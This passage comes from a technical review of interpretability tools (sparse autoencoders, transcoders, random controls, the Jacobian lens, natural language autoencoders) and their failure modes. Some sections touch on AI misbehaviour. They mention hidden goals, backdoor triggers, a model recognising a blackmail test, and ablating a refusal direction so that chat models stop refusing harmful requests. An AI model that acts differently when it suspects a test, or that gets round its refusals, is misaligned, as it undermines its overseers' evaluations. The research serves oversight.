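Negatively correlated features also cause problems. An entry for French poetry could acquire a negative component of Harry Potter, since the two rarely occur together, and the entry would then respond to the absence of Harry Potter.

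In two real models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs picked out known concepts best when around 200 entries were active. Many publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100 active. The evidence that 200 is close to the right number is indirect, because it relies on a measure of how much dictionary entries overlap. In the artificial data, this measure reached its minimum at the true number. In Gemma the minimum was broad, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

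### The Donkey Kong transistors

Tools can also show structure that isn't there, or that doesn't mean what it seems to. Both errors occurred when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulation of an old microchip with 3,510 transistors in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used three video games as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated only the start-up of each.

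"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an ablation experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A few hundred others were needed by some games but not all, and some of these were needed only by *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors do small generic jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter for that game's start-up. The ablation correctly identified them as necessary for *Donkey Kong*, but the obvious interpretation, that they are specialized for that game, was false.

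Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and looked for tuning. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn, but none of the five they showed directly helped set it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about it.

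Other methods did better. One, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, correctly detected that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result. But it missed the influence in the other direction during *Pitfall*. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but they don't explain how a chip adds two numbers or follows a program.

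Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. They also attribute part of the failure to the games the chip was running. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead, removing transistors might have revealed what each was for. This problem is easier to avoid in a language model, because interpretability researchers can design prompts that at least roughly isolate one operation.

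### A replacement that works differently

A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. It uses only a few active entries to do this, so researchers can study it as a readable substitute for the layer. This adds a new source of error, because the transcoder can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently.

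Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two simple units per number are enough:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on random lists learned these units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra unit that responded to this list and produced the whole answer on its own. Training for sparsity favours this shortcut because it uses one active unit instead of three. The original layer has no such unit and processes that list like any other.

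The outputs match on the repeated list itself but differ on nearby inputs. Suppose the extra entry computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result in the first three places. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9, the entry gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1). A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers depend on each other.

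Olah removed the extra entry by penalising the transcoder whenever it responded to small changes in the input differently from the original layer. The remaining entries were still slightly off, and a transcoder can partly evade the penalty. Olah presents this as a preliminary result, like one shared at a lab meeting, but it does show that a readable and accurate replacement can contain a mechanism the original lacks. It doesn't show how often that happens in language models, though their training text does contain a lot of repetition.

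### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a useful control for any tool meant to reveal what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. For 100 entries sampled from each SAE, another language model wrote a description of each entry from example texts, then used it to judge which highlighted words actually activated the entry.

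In many settings the scores were about as good for the random models as for the trained ones. They fell almost to chance only in a further control, where the model received each word as a new list of random numbers every time it appeared.

That control suggests where the interpretable entries come from. In an ordinary random network, a word such as "Paris" always enters as the same list of numbers. The layers scramble the list, but they scramble it consistently. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same few strengths along new directions. An SAE can find the direction for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will then score very well. (Real layers are not just matrices, but in small simulations random nonlinear layers also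 kept this structure, and perhaps sharpened it.)

The activations do contain the entry, but it would be wrong to credit it to training. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the entries were becoming more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. The SAEs were therefore finding different things in the two kinds of model, and the standard score did not reflect the difference.

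Other comparisons have gone better for SAEs. Anthropic researchers found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models. SAEs also extracted considerably more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, does not appear as a word in the input, so a random network cannot simply pass it through.

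*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the reverse control, in which the model was real and parts of the SAE were random. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third let the directions move but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The headline scores were close:

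| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than it looks, because the baseline that came closest on reconstruction and editing is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. In Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. When the directions were completely fixed, variance explained dropped to 0.58, and the editing score was roughly 0.6 instead of just over 0.7. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates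 SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems about right.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. With a common analysis of the time, some voxels in the salmon seemed to respond. If a researcher tests 50,000 of a scan's voxels at a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand, about 50 will pass by chance.

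In the salmon study, no active clusters remained once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The study showed why that correction is needed, though people often cite it as proof that functional MRI can't be trusted. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, traces some of the confusion to the study's only figure, which shows the result before the correction. The corrected result appears only in the text.

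*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The researchers fed film reviews to a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A probe trained on the activations still told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. To check what training had added, they compared probes on the real BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. If $k$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the real model, the probability of such a result by luck is estimated as

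$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

so with 100 copies the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

Every layer of the real BERT easily beat random guessing, but none beat the random copies by a statistically reliable margin. This is probably because words like "awful" reveal a review's sentiment, and even random layers preserve information about which words it contained. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the copies did grow in the later layers. On a test of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers reliably beat the random copies.

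The test can also confirm a finding. In another model, the researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers representing each word before the first layer explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers improved it slightly, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead of the random one. Its layers had learned some geography, though less than one would infer from comparing the probes with guessing.

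The comparison with the salmon fails here because a random network does contain information about its input. Correcting for the number of tests removed the whole effect in the salmon, which had no information about the photographs, but it will not stop a probe from finding information that the network contains.

### From toy networks to large models

The direction of the bias probably carries over to large models better than its size. Language models also learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and some subjects are far more common than others in their training text. Lampinen and colleagues found related biases in small transformers, but with exceptions. In strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature dominated near the output, while the depth of nesting dominated at the end of the encoder, the part of the transformer that reads the input. Some image networks favoured shape over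 colour, although they learned colour first. Even the original result could reverse slightly when the training method Adam was combined with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The bias may also be less harmful with natural data. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on ordinary photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex ones still played a part. Their own experiments gave every feature an equivalent role, so simpler features could not matter more.

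The recovery rates for planted features are harder to apply to real models. The planted features were independent of each other and pointed in random directions, whereas real features occur in related groups, and a model that has to use its features may keep the important ones further apart. The researchers argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That is plausible for related features, but recovery was 43% for one design and under 10% for the others, which shows how much the results depend on the details.

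The random controls used real language models, so their results require less extrapolation, although none of the models had more than about eight billion parameters. These controls show that good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they don't measure how much the SAE missed.

For safety, the worrying case is a hidden goal that a model learns late in training, that is rarely active, and that depends on a combination of cues. Each of these properties was associated with weak representation in at least some of these experiments. However, a feature that is hard to compute can still be easy to read once the model has computed it. The odd-or-even answer in the small network lay along a single direction by the last layer, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 one steering vector changed how often the model misbehaved in a test.

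## What the tools leave unexplained in real language models

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers can't count the ones a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses. But they can measure the SAE's residual exactly and look for structure in it. Finding structure there doesn't show whether the model depends on it, because activations can vary a lot in ways that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

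### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) borrowed the astronomers' term "dark matter" for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. Earlier work had shown that this error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but apparently levels off above zero. To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues split it into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it could not.

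When an SAE lacks a feature, a linear map can predict the resulting error. Suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has learned a direction for only the first. It reconstructs (3, 2) as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 2). A matrix that sets the first entry to zero and keeps the second gives the right error for every activation. Now suppose the SAE also has a direction for the second entry but uses it only when that entry is above 1. The error is then 0.9 when the entry is 0.9, and 0 when the entry is 2. No matrix can reproduce an error that grows with the entry and then drops to zero.

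Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicted the error across 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. That gives

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n(x)$$

where $Bx$ is the linear error and $n(x)$ is the nonlinear error. The second name is easy to misread. In the example with the threshold, the feature is an ordinary direction and the nonlinearity comes from the SAE, so a large nonlinear error doesn't prove that the model represents anything nonlinearly.

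Across hundreds of SAEs for three models with two to nine billion weights, the linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary while holding the number of active entries fixed shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same size. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, widening the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error there at that sparsity. Wide SAEs also did worst on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones.

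The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in kind, though not dramatically. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error, whose entries were also about five percentage points harder to describe. A better method of choosing which entries to activate cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder's poor selection of entries is probably not the main source of nonlinear error.

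Much of the linear error may consist of specialist features that a general dictionary is too small to include. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance. They left a smaller error, but a greater share of it was nonlinear. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and femur injuries, while the examples from Gemma Scope included features for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

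For safety work, this remedy requires knowing which text to train on. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat did. A team looking for features of deception would similarly need examples of the model deceiving someone, which the team may not have.

### Whether the model uses what is left

The parts of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct clearly matter in total. Researchers can measure their effect by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become. O'Neill and colleagues report that doing this to GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries, raised its prediction loss to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

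Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear errors back separately. Each repaired the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear error perhaps doing slightly better than expected. This is evidence against dismissing the nonlinear error as noise, but it doesn't suggest that the model's most important processing is concentrated there. The results are averages over ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about a process that operates only when a model recognises a test.

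The damage a reconstruction does to a model's predictions is hard to interpret without a comparison. An early study found that SAE errors did more harm than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs were missing something special. The gap disappeared when other researchers compared SAE errors with a more realistic change, a shift along the difference between two real activations. Random changes do unusually little harm because they mostly move an activation in directions the model rarely uses.

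### One direction with nearly all the variance

A single direction can also make variance explained misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, examines this problem. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain positions, such as the start of the text. These *massive activations* can stay almost the same whatever the text is about. Early layers produce them, and later attention heads attend to those positions by default.

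Variance depends on squared distances, so a few huge numbers can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

The correction is simple to derive. Let $V$ be the total variance, $w$ the dominant direction's share of it and $E$ the SAE's total squared error. The error has a part along the dominant direction, $E_1$, and a part outside it, $E_2$, and because the two are at right angles, $E = E_1 + E_2$. The reported unexplained share is

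$$U = \frac{E}{V}$$

The variance outside the dominant direction is $(1 - w)V$, so the unexplained share of that variance is

$$U_2 = \frac{E_2}{(1 - w)V}$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes $E_1$ close to zero and $E_2$ close to $E$. Substituting gives

$$U_2 \approx \frac{E}{(1 - w)V} = \frac{U}{1 - w}$$

If the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance, the factor $1/(1-w)$ is 10, so an SAE that explains 98% of the total variance leaves 20% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The formula matched their measurements to within 0.2%.

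The corrected score doesn't show that the SAEs missed a third of what Qwen computes, because it is still based on variance and gives the strongest remaining directions the most weight. Variance reveals little about a direction's role. The dominant direction, for example, can hold almost all the variance while carrying hardly any information about the text, yet earlier researchers found that removing individual weights that produce massive activations can severely damage a model.

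Many published SAEs largely avoid the problem, as the ratios Delisle and Tan measured for public collections show:

| Public SAEs | Typical error outside the dominant direction, relative to the reported error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 times |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 times |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen Scope | 98.8 times |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because Qwen Scope's training data excluded extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan also excluded the most extreme activations, less than 1% of the total, the ratio dropped to about 1.03. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so massive activations can't explain much of the dark matter they measured.

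### Important features that do not recur

Each SAE training run starts from different random numbers. If training finds the model's own features, two runs on the same data should find mostly the same ones, and the most important features should be the most consistent. Delisle and Tan found that the most important entries in an SAE were less likely to reappear in a second run than entries chosen at random. They ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero, and counted an entry as matched if some entry in the second run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

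The dominant direction causes this, because an SAE can build it in many ways. Suppose it points along (1, 0) with strength 10. One entry with the same direction and strength rebuilds it perfectly. So do two entries pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their sideways parts cancel. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also works, with different strengths. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active entries, so if it has entries to spare, training doesn't favor any one solution, and each run reaches a different one.

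The cancellation also explains why these entries look so important. Setting the second entry of the first pair to zero leaves (5, 3.75) in place of (10, 0), which adds a sideways component of 3.75 that was never in the model's activations. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways component of each top entry's contribution, and this caused 88–100% of the average damage, so the ranking largely measured a side effect of how the SAE divided one direction.

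Researchers use rankings like this to choose which features to study, so the errors could affect what they investigate as well as what they measure. Someone who started at the top of GPT-2's list would spend weeks on features that another training run would not produce.

Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 entries that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen, reducing the unexplained share from 33% to about 22%, but fell by less than 5% in the other models. An easier fix for an existing SAE is to leave entries that partly follow the dominant direction out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of entries and raised the recurrence rate to 77.5–96%.

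Penalising the total strength of the active entries also works, because two slanted entries need more strength than one straight entry. In the example, they need 12.5 instead of 10. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised the recurrence rate from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Older SAEs, which already had this penalty, never showed the problem.

None of these fixes makes the whole dictionary stable. With the dominant direction removed, between 44% and 68% of all entries recurred, about the same as before. Some of the entries that did not recur may be different ways of dividing up the same space. A separate study found that the subspaces spanned by unstable entries mostly recur. This gives more reason to trust the information in a dictionary as a whole than the meaning of any one entry.

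### Circles

Some of what models represent isn't a single direction, even when an SAE reconstructs it well. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) says a feature needs several dimensions, and calls it *irreducible*, if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A place is reducible in the first way, because it splits into latitude and longitude, and "breed of dog" is reducible in the second, because it splits into poodle, beagle and so on.

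Points on a circle pass this test because a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and both are nonzero at most points. Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the months of the year arranged the same way. With seven evenly spaced days, moving forward two days means turning two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees. When they intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly.

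SAEs tend to divide a circle among many entries that each cover a short arc, since only one or two of them then need to be active at a time. A researcher browsing the dictionary would see separate entries for Monday and Tuesday and might never suspect that they are parts of the same circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping entries that pointed in similar directions, so the SAE had preserved the structure even though individual entries didn't show it.

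The smooth circle may be partly the researchers' own addition, because they have only seven averages, one per weekday, and choose the curve that connects them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer. Later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

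Activations from tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday formed seven clusters, so real text didn't fill the gaps between days either. Time of day was the most plausible thing to find there, and Engels and colleagues had reported that early and late times shift a day's activation toward its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

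So for weekdays, seven separate entries might describe the model better than a continuous circle would. But the calendar order is still real, and a list of entries doesn't show it.

### A curve for counting characters

A stronger case for curved structure comes from a task that sounds trivial. When text has a fixed line width, a model that continues it has to start a new line before a word runs past the edge. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to keep a running count of characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A *manifold* is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

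The model adds up the lengths of its tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Families of sparse features cover the curve, with each feature responding to a range of totals. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Attention heads then twist the curves, which helps the model compute how much room is left.

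The computation here rotates the whole curve. It is accurate to describe one dictionary entry as responding to counts between, say, 35 and 50, but reading a dozen such descriptions one by one would not reveal the rotation. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis on open-weight models. The SAE features again recovered fine-grained position in the line, with responses that rose and fell like a neuron's tuning curve. But automatically written descriptions of these features often did not mention their role in counting.

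The residual doesn't show this kind of loss. The SAE captured the position, so its score counts the position as explained variance. The relationship between entries was lost when someone read them. Measurements of dark matter therefore omit some of what researchers fail to see. They also include some things that don't matter.

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs that such curves crowd other features out of real SAEs. If many entries lie along one curve, neighbouring entries should point in nearly the same direction, so they measured how closely neighbouring entries align. They found differences between language and vision models but did not settle whether this crowding occurs.

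### The Jacobian lens

Tools that output words might seem to avoid these problems, because nobody has to interpret a list of dictionary entries. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced one such tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in July 2026. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

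A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if a researcher nudged each number in an earlier activation. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged these tables over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's normal final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token one direction in activation space.

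In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of the word being copied. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and after the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

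The lens is still linear and limited by its vocabulary. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own, although the paper describes extensions for longer words and phrases. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide effects. If a direction makes the word "refuse" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would not associate it with "refuse".

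The lens's word directions account for only a small part of an activation. The researchers rebuilt activations as closely as they could from a few word directions at a time, usually no more than 25. This never explained more than 10% of the variance. They also isolated activations for individual concepts by asking the model to talk about a concept and subtracting the average for 100 others. For a typical concept, word directions explained only 6–7% of the variance.

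The researchers then tested what each part does by repeating the experiment in which the model thinks of something and names it. Swapping concepts using the small part put the new answer among the model's top five choices 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they used the remaining 93%, scaled to the same size. A tool that missed the small part would explain almost as much of the variance but miss most of what determined the answer.

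That result arises partly because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The other 93% may matter for things the model does without being able to report them. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a story written in the past tense, it got the tense right, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The lens has been useful in audits, but it could miss a harmful habit that shaped the model's output as the tense did, without any related word appearing in the lens.

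### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders write whole passages, so single tokens don't limit them. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description that one copy of the model writes and $R(z)$ is the activation that a second copy rebuilds from it.

This loss does not require $z$ to be true, or even readable. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. They therefore first have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They train both copies on these guesses, which explains 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, raising this to 60–80%.

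The finished descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names and details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important claims with another method. These tests cover only statements about the input, and nobody has measured the error rate for statements about the model's reasoning.

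Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several other limits. The copy that writes the description might draw its own inferences and report something the activation doesn't contain. A model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a *backdoor* (a behaviour someone has trained a model to show only after a particular cue). The descriptions also cover what an activation contains at one point, not how the model computed it, so they would not reveal anything like the twisting curves behind character counting.

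Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, so reading every position becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Researchers then have to choose where to look, which is an old problem in brain recording. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each response. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this method detected recognition less often than reading the model's answers did. The model had sometimes written that it suspected a test, but in a passage too short for the 50 samples to hit reliably.

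Another group of researchers tested how much the initial guesses matter, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had Claude write false statements about each passage, then trained a natural language autoencoder starting from those statements. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder that started from ordinary guesses. But when another Claude model checked the claims against the text, it judged 99.3% of those from the first autoencoder implausible. It judged only 7.6% of the ordinary version's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

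Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. False statements remained because they still carried information. A wrong description of a recipe differs from one of a court case, so the second copy can learn which activations go with which kind of error.

The false descriptions also usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The researchers trained another version using only the final paragraph of each guess, which is about that last word, and it explained 67% of the variance. A score close to 70% may therefore require little more than the last word and a rough idea of the subject. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than these small versions, but far more of its claims were true.

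## What successful steering does and does not show

Variance explained is a poor guide to what a model uses, so researchers often offer steering as stronger evidence. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse a request, then its later layers respond to that direction in a way that changes its output. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction when it refuses, or that it relies on it alone.

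### How a strong push hides other causes

Suppose a model computes three signals, for danger ($d$), missing information ($m$) and inability to help ($u$), and refuses a request when

$$d + m + u > 4$$

Ordinary requests give each of the three signals a value between 0 and 5, and adding 10 to any one of them makes the model refuse everything. Three researchers could each steer along a different signal and each report having found the refusal direction. Adding 10 is so large a change that the other two signals no longer affect the result, so the experiment can't show how much they normally contribute. If the sum also included a fourth signal that is always zero in ordinary text, steering along it would work just as well, even though it had never caused a refusal in ordinary text.

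Ablation helps with the fourth signal, since removing it changes nothing. But its result depends on the test requests. If they are all dangerous and otherwise clear, removing $d$ stops every refusal, and a researcher may conclude that refusal in general depends on $d$. Ablation can also miss a signal that the model uses. If $d$ and $m$ are both 5, the model still refuses after the researcher removes only one of them.

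Researchers usually get the direction they steer with from a difference of averages, a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so any bias in those tools carries over. For an XOR, for example, the difference of averages is a vector of zeros, which gives researchers no direction to steer with. Lampinen and colleagues accept a common standard under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably read the information from it and changing it changes behaviour as expected. Researchers can't apply this standard to a direction that their tools never found.

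Control is enough for some purposes. For example, a team that steers a model to suppress its recognition of tests needs the model's behaviour to change, whether or not other directions are involved.

### One refusal direction, or several

Refusal is the best-studied case. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the fewest side effects. Removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

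Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than a study of how best to find such directions. They also say the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. The yoga answer fits that reading, since the model described yoga as a hazard when it refused. Removing the direction also consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the direction affects more than the decision to refuse.

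The method ranked the candidate directions and kept the best one, so it would have returned one direction per model however many mechanisms the model had. The large effect of removing that direction is still evidence against several separate mechanisms that could each trigger a refusal of these requests, because removing one would have left the others working. But the requests were all harmful in the usual sense, so the experiment couldn't reveal mechanisms for refusing anything else.

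Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averages to look for any direction that controlled refusal with few side effects. Removing the directions they found reduced TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less. They then looked for *cones*. The cone between two directions $a$ and $b$ contains every mixture

$$\lambda_1 a + \lambda_2 b, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0$$

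and the search favoured cones in which every mixture controlled refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest mixtures got worse as the number of dimensions grew.

The directions that define a cone are at right angles, but they can still affect each other because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of a perpendicular pair weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement, and each had a clear effect on refusal. Removing more of them together had a larger effect.

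This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that models normally use them all, because a search through thousands of dimensions for anything with an effect may find directions like the fourth signal in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that text optimised to weaken one of the new directions could do so when added to a prompt, and sometimes stopped the model from refusing. The model's input can therefore affect that direction, but ordinary requests may not.

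The first answer also influenced the second, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised toward sample responses they had generated by steering with a direction found by the 2024 method. They were therefore looking for other ways to reproduce that direction's effect. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

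In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) put together 11 sets of prompts, including requests for hate speech, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. They then computed a direction for each set, as a difference of averages, in three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

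The 11 directions looked almost identical by refusal rate. Steering with any one of them at the reported strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The content of the refusals differed, though. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

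A shared component could explain both results. Write each direction as $r_i = s + t_i$, where $s$ is common to all kinds of refusal and $t_i$ is specific to one. If the two parts have equal lengths and all the parts are at right angles, the cosine similarity between any two directions is

$$\frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

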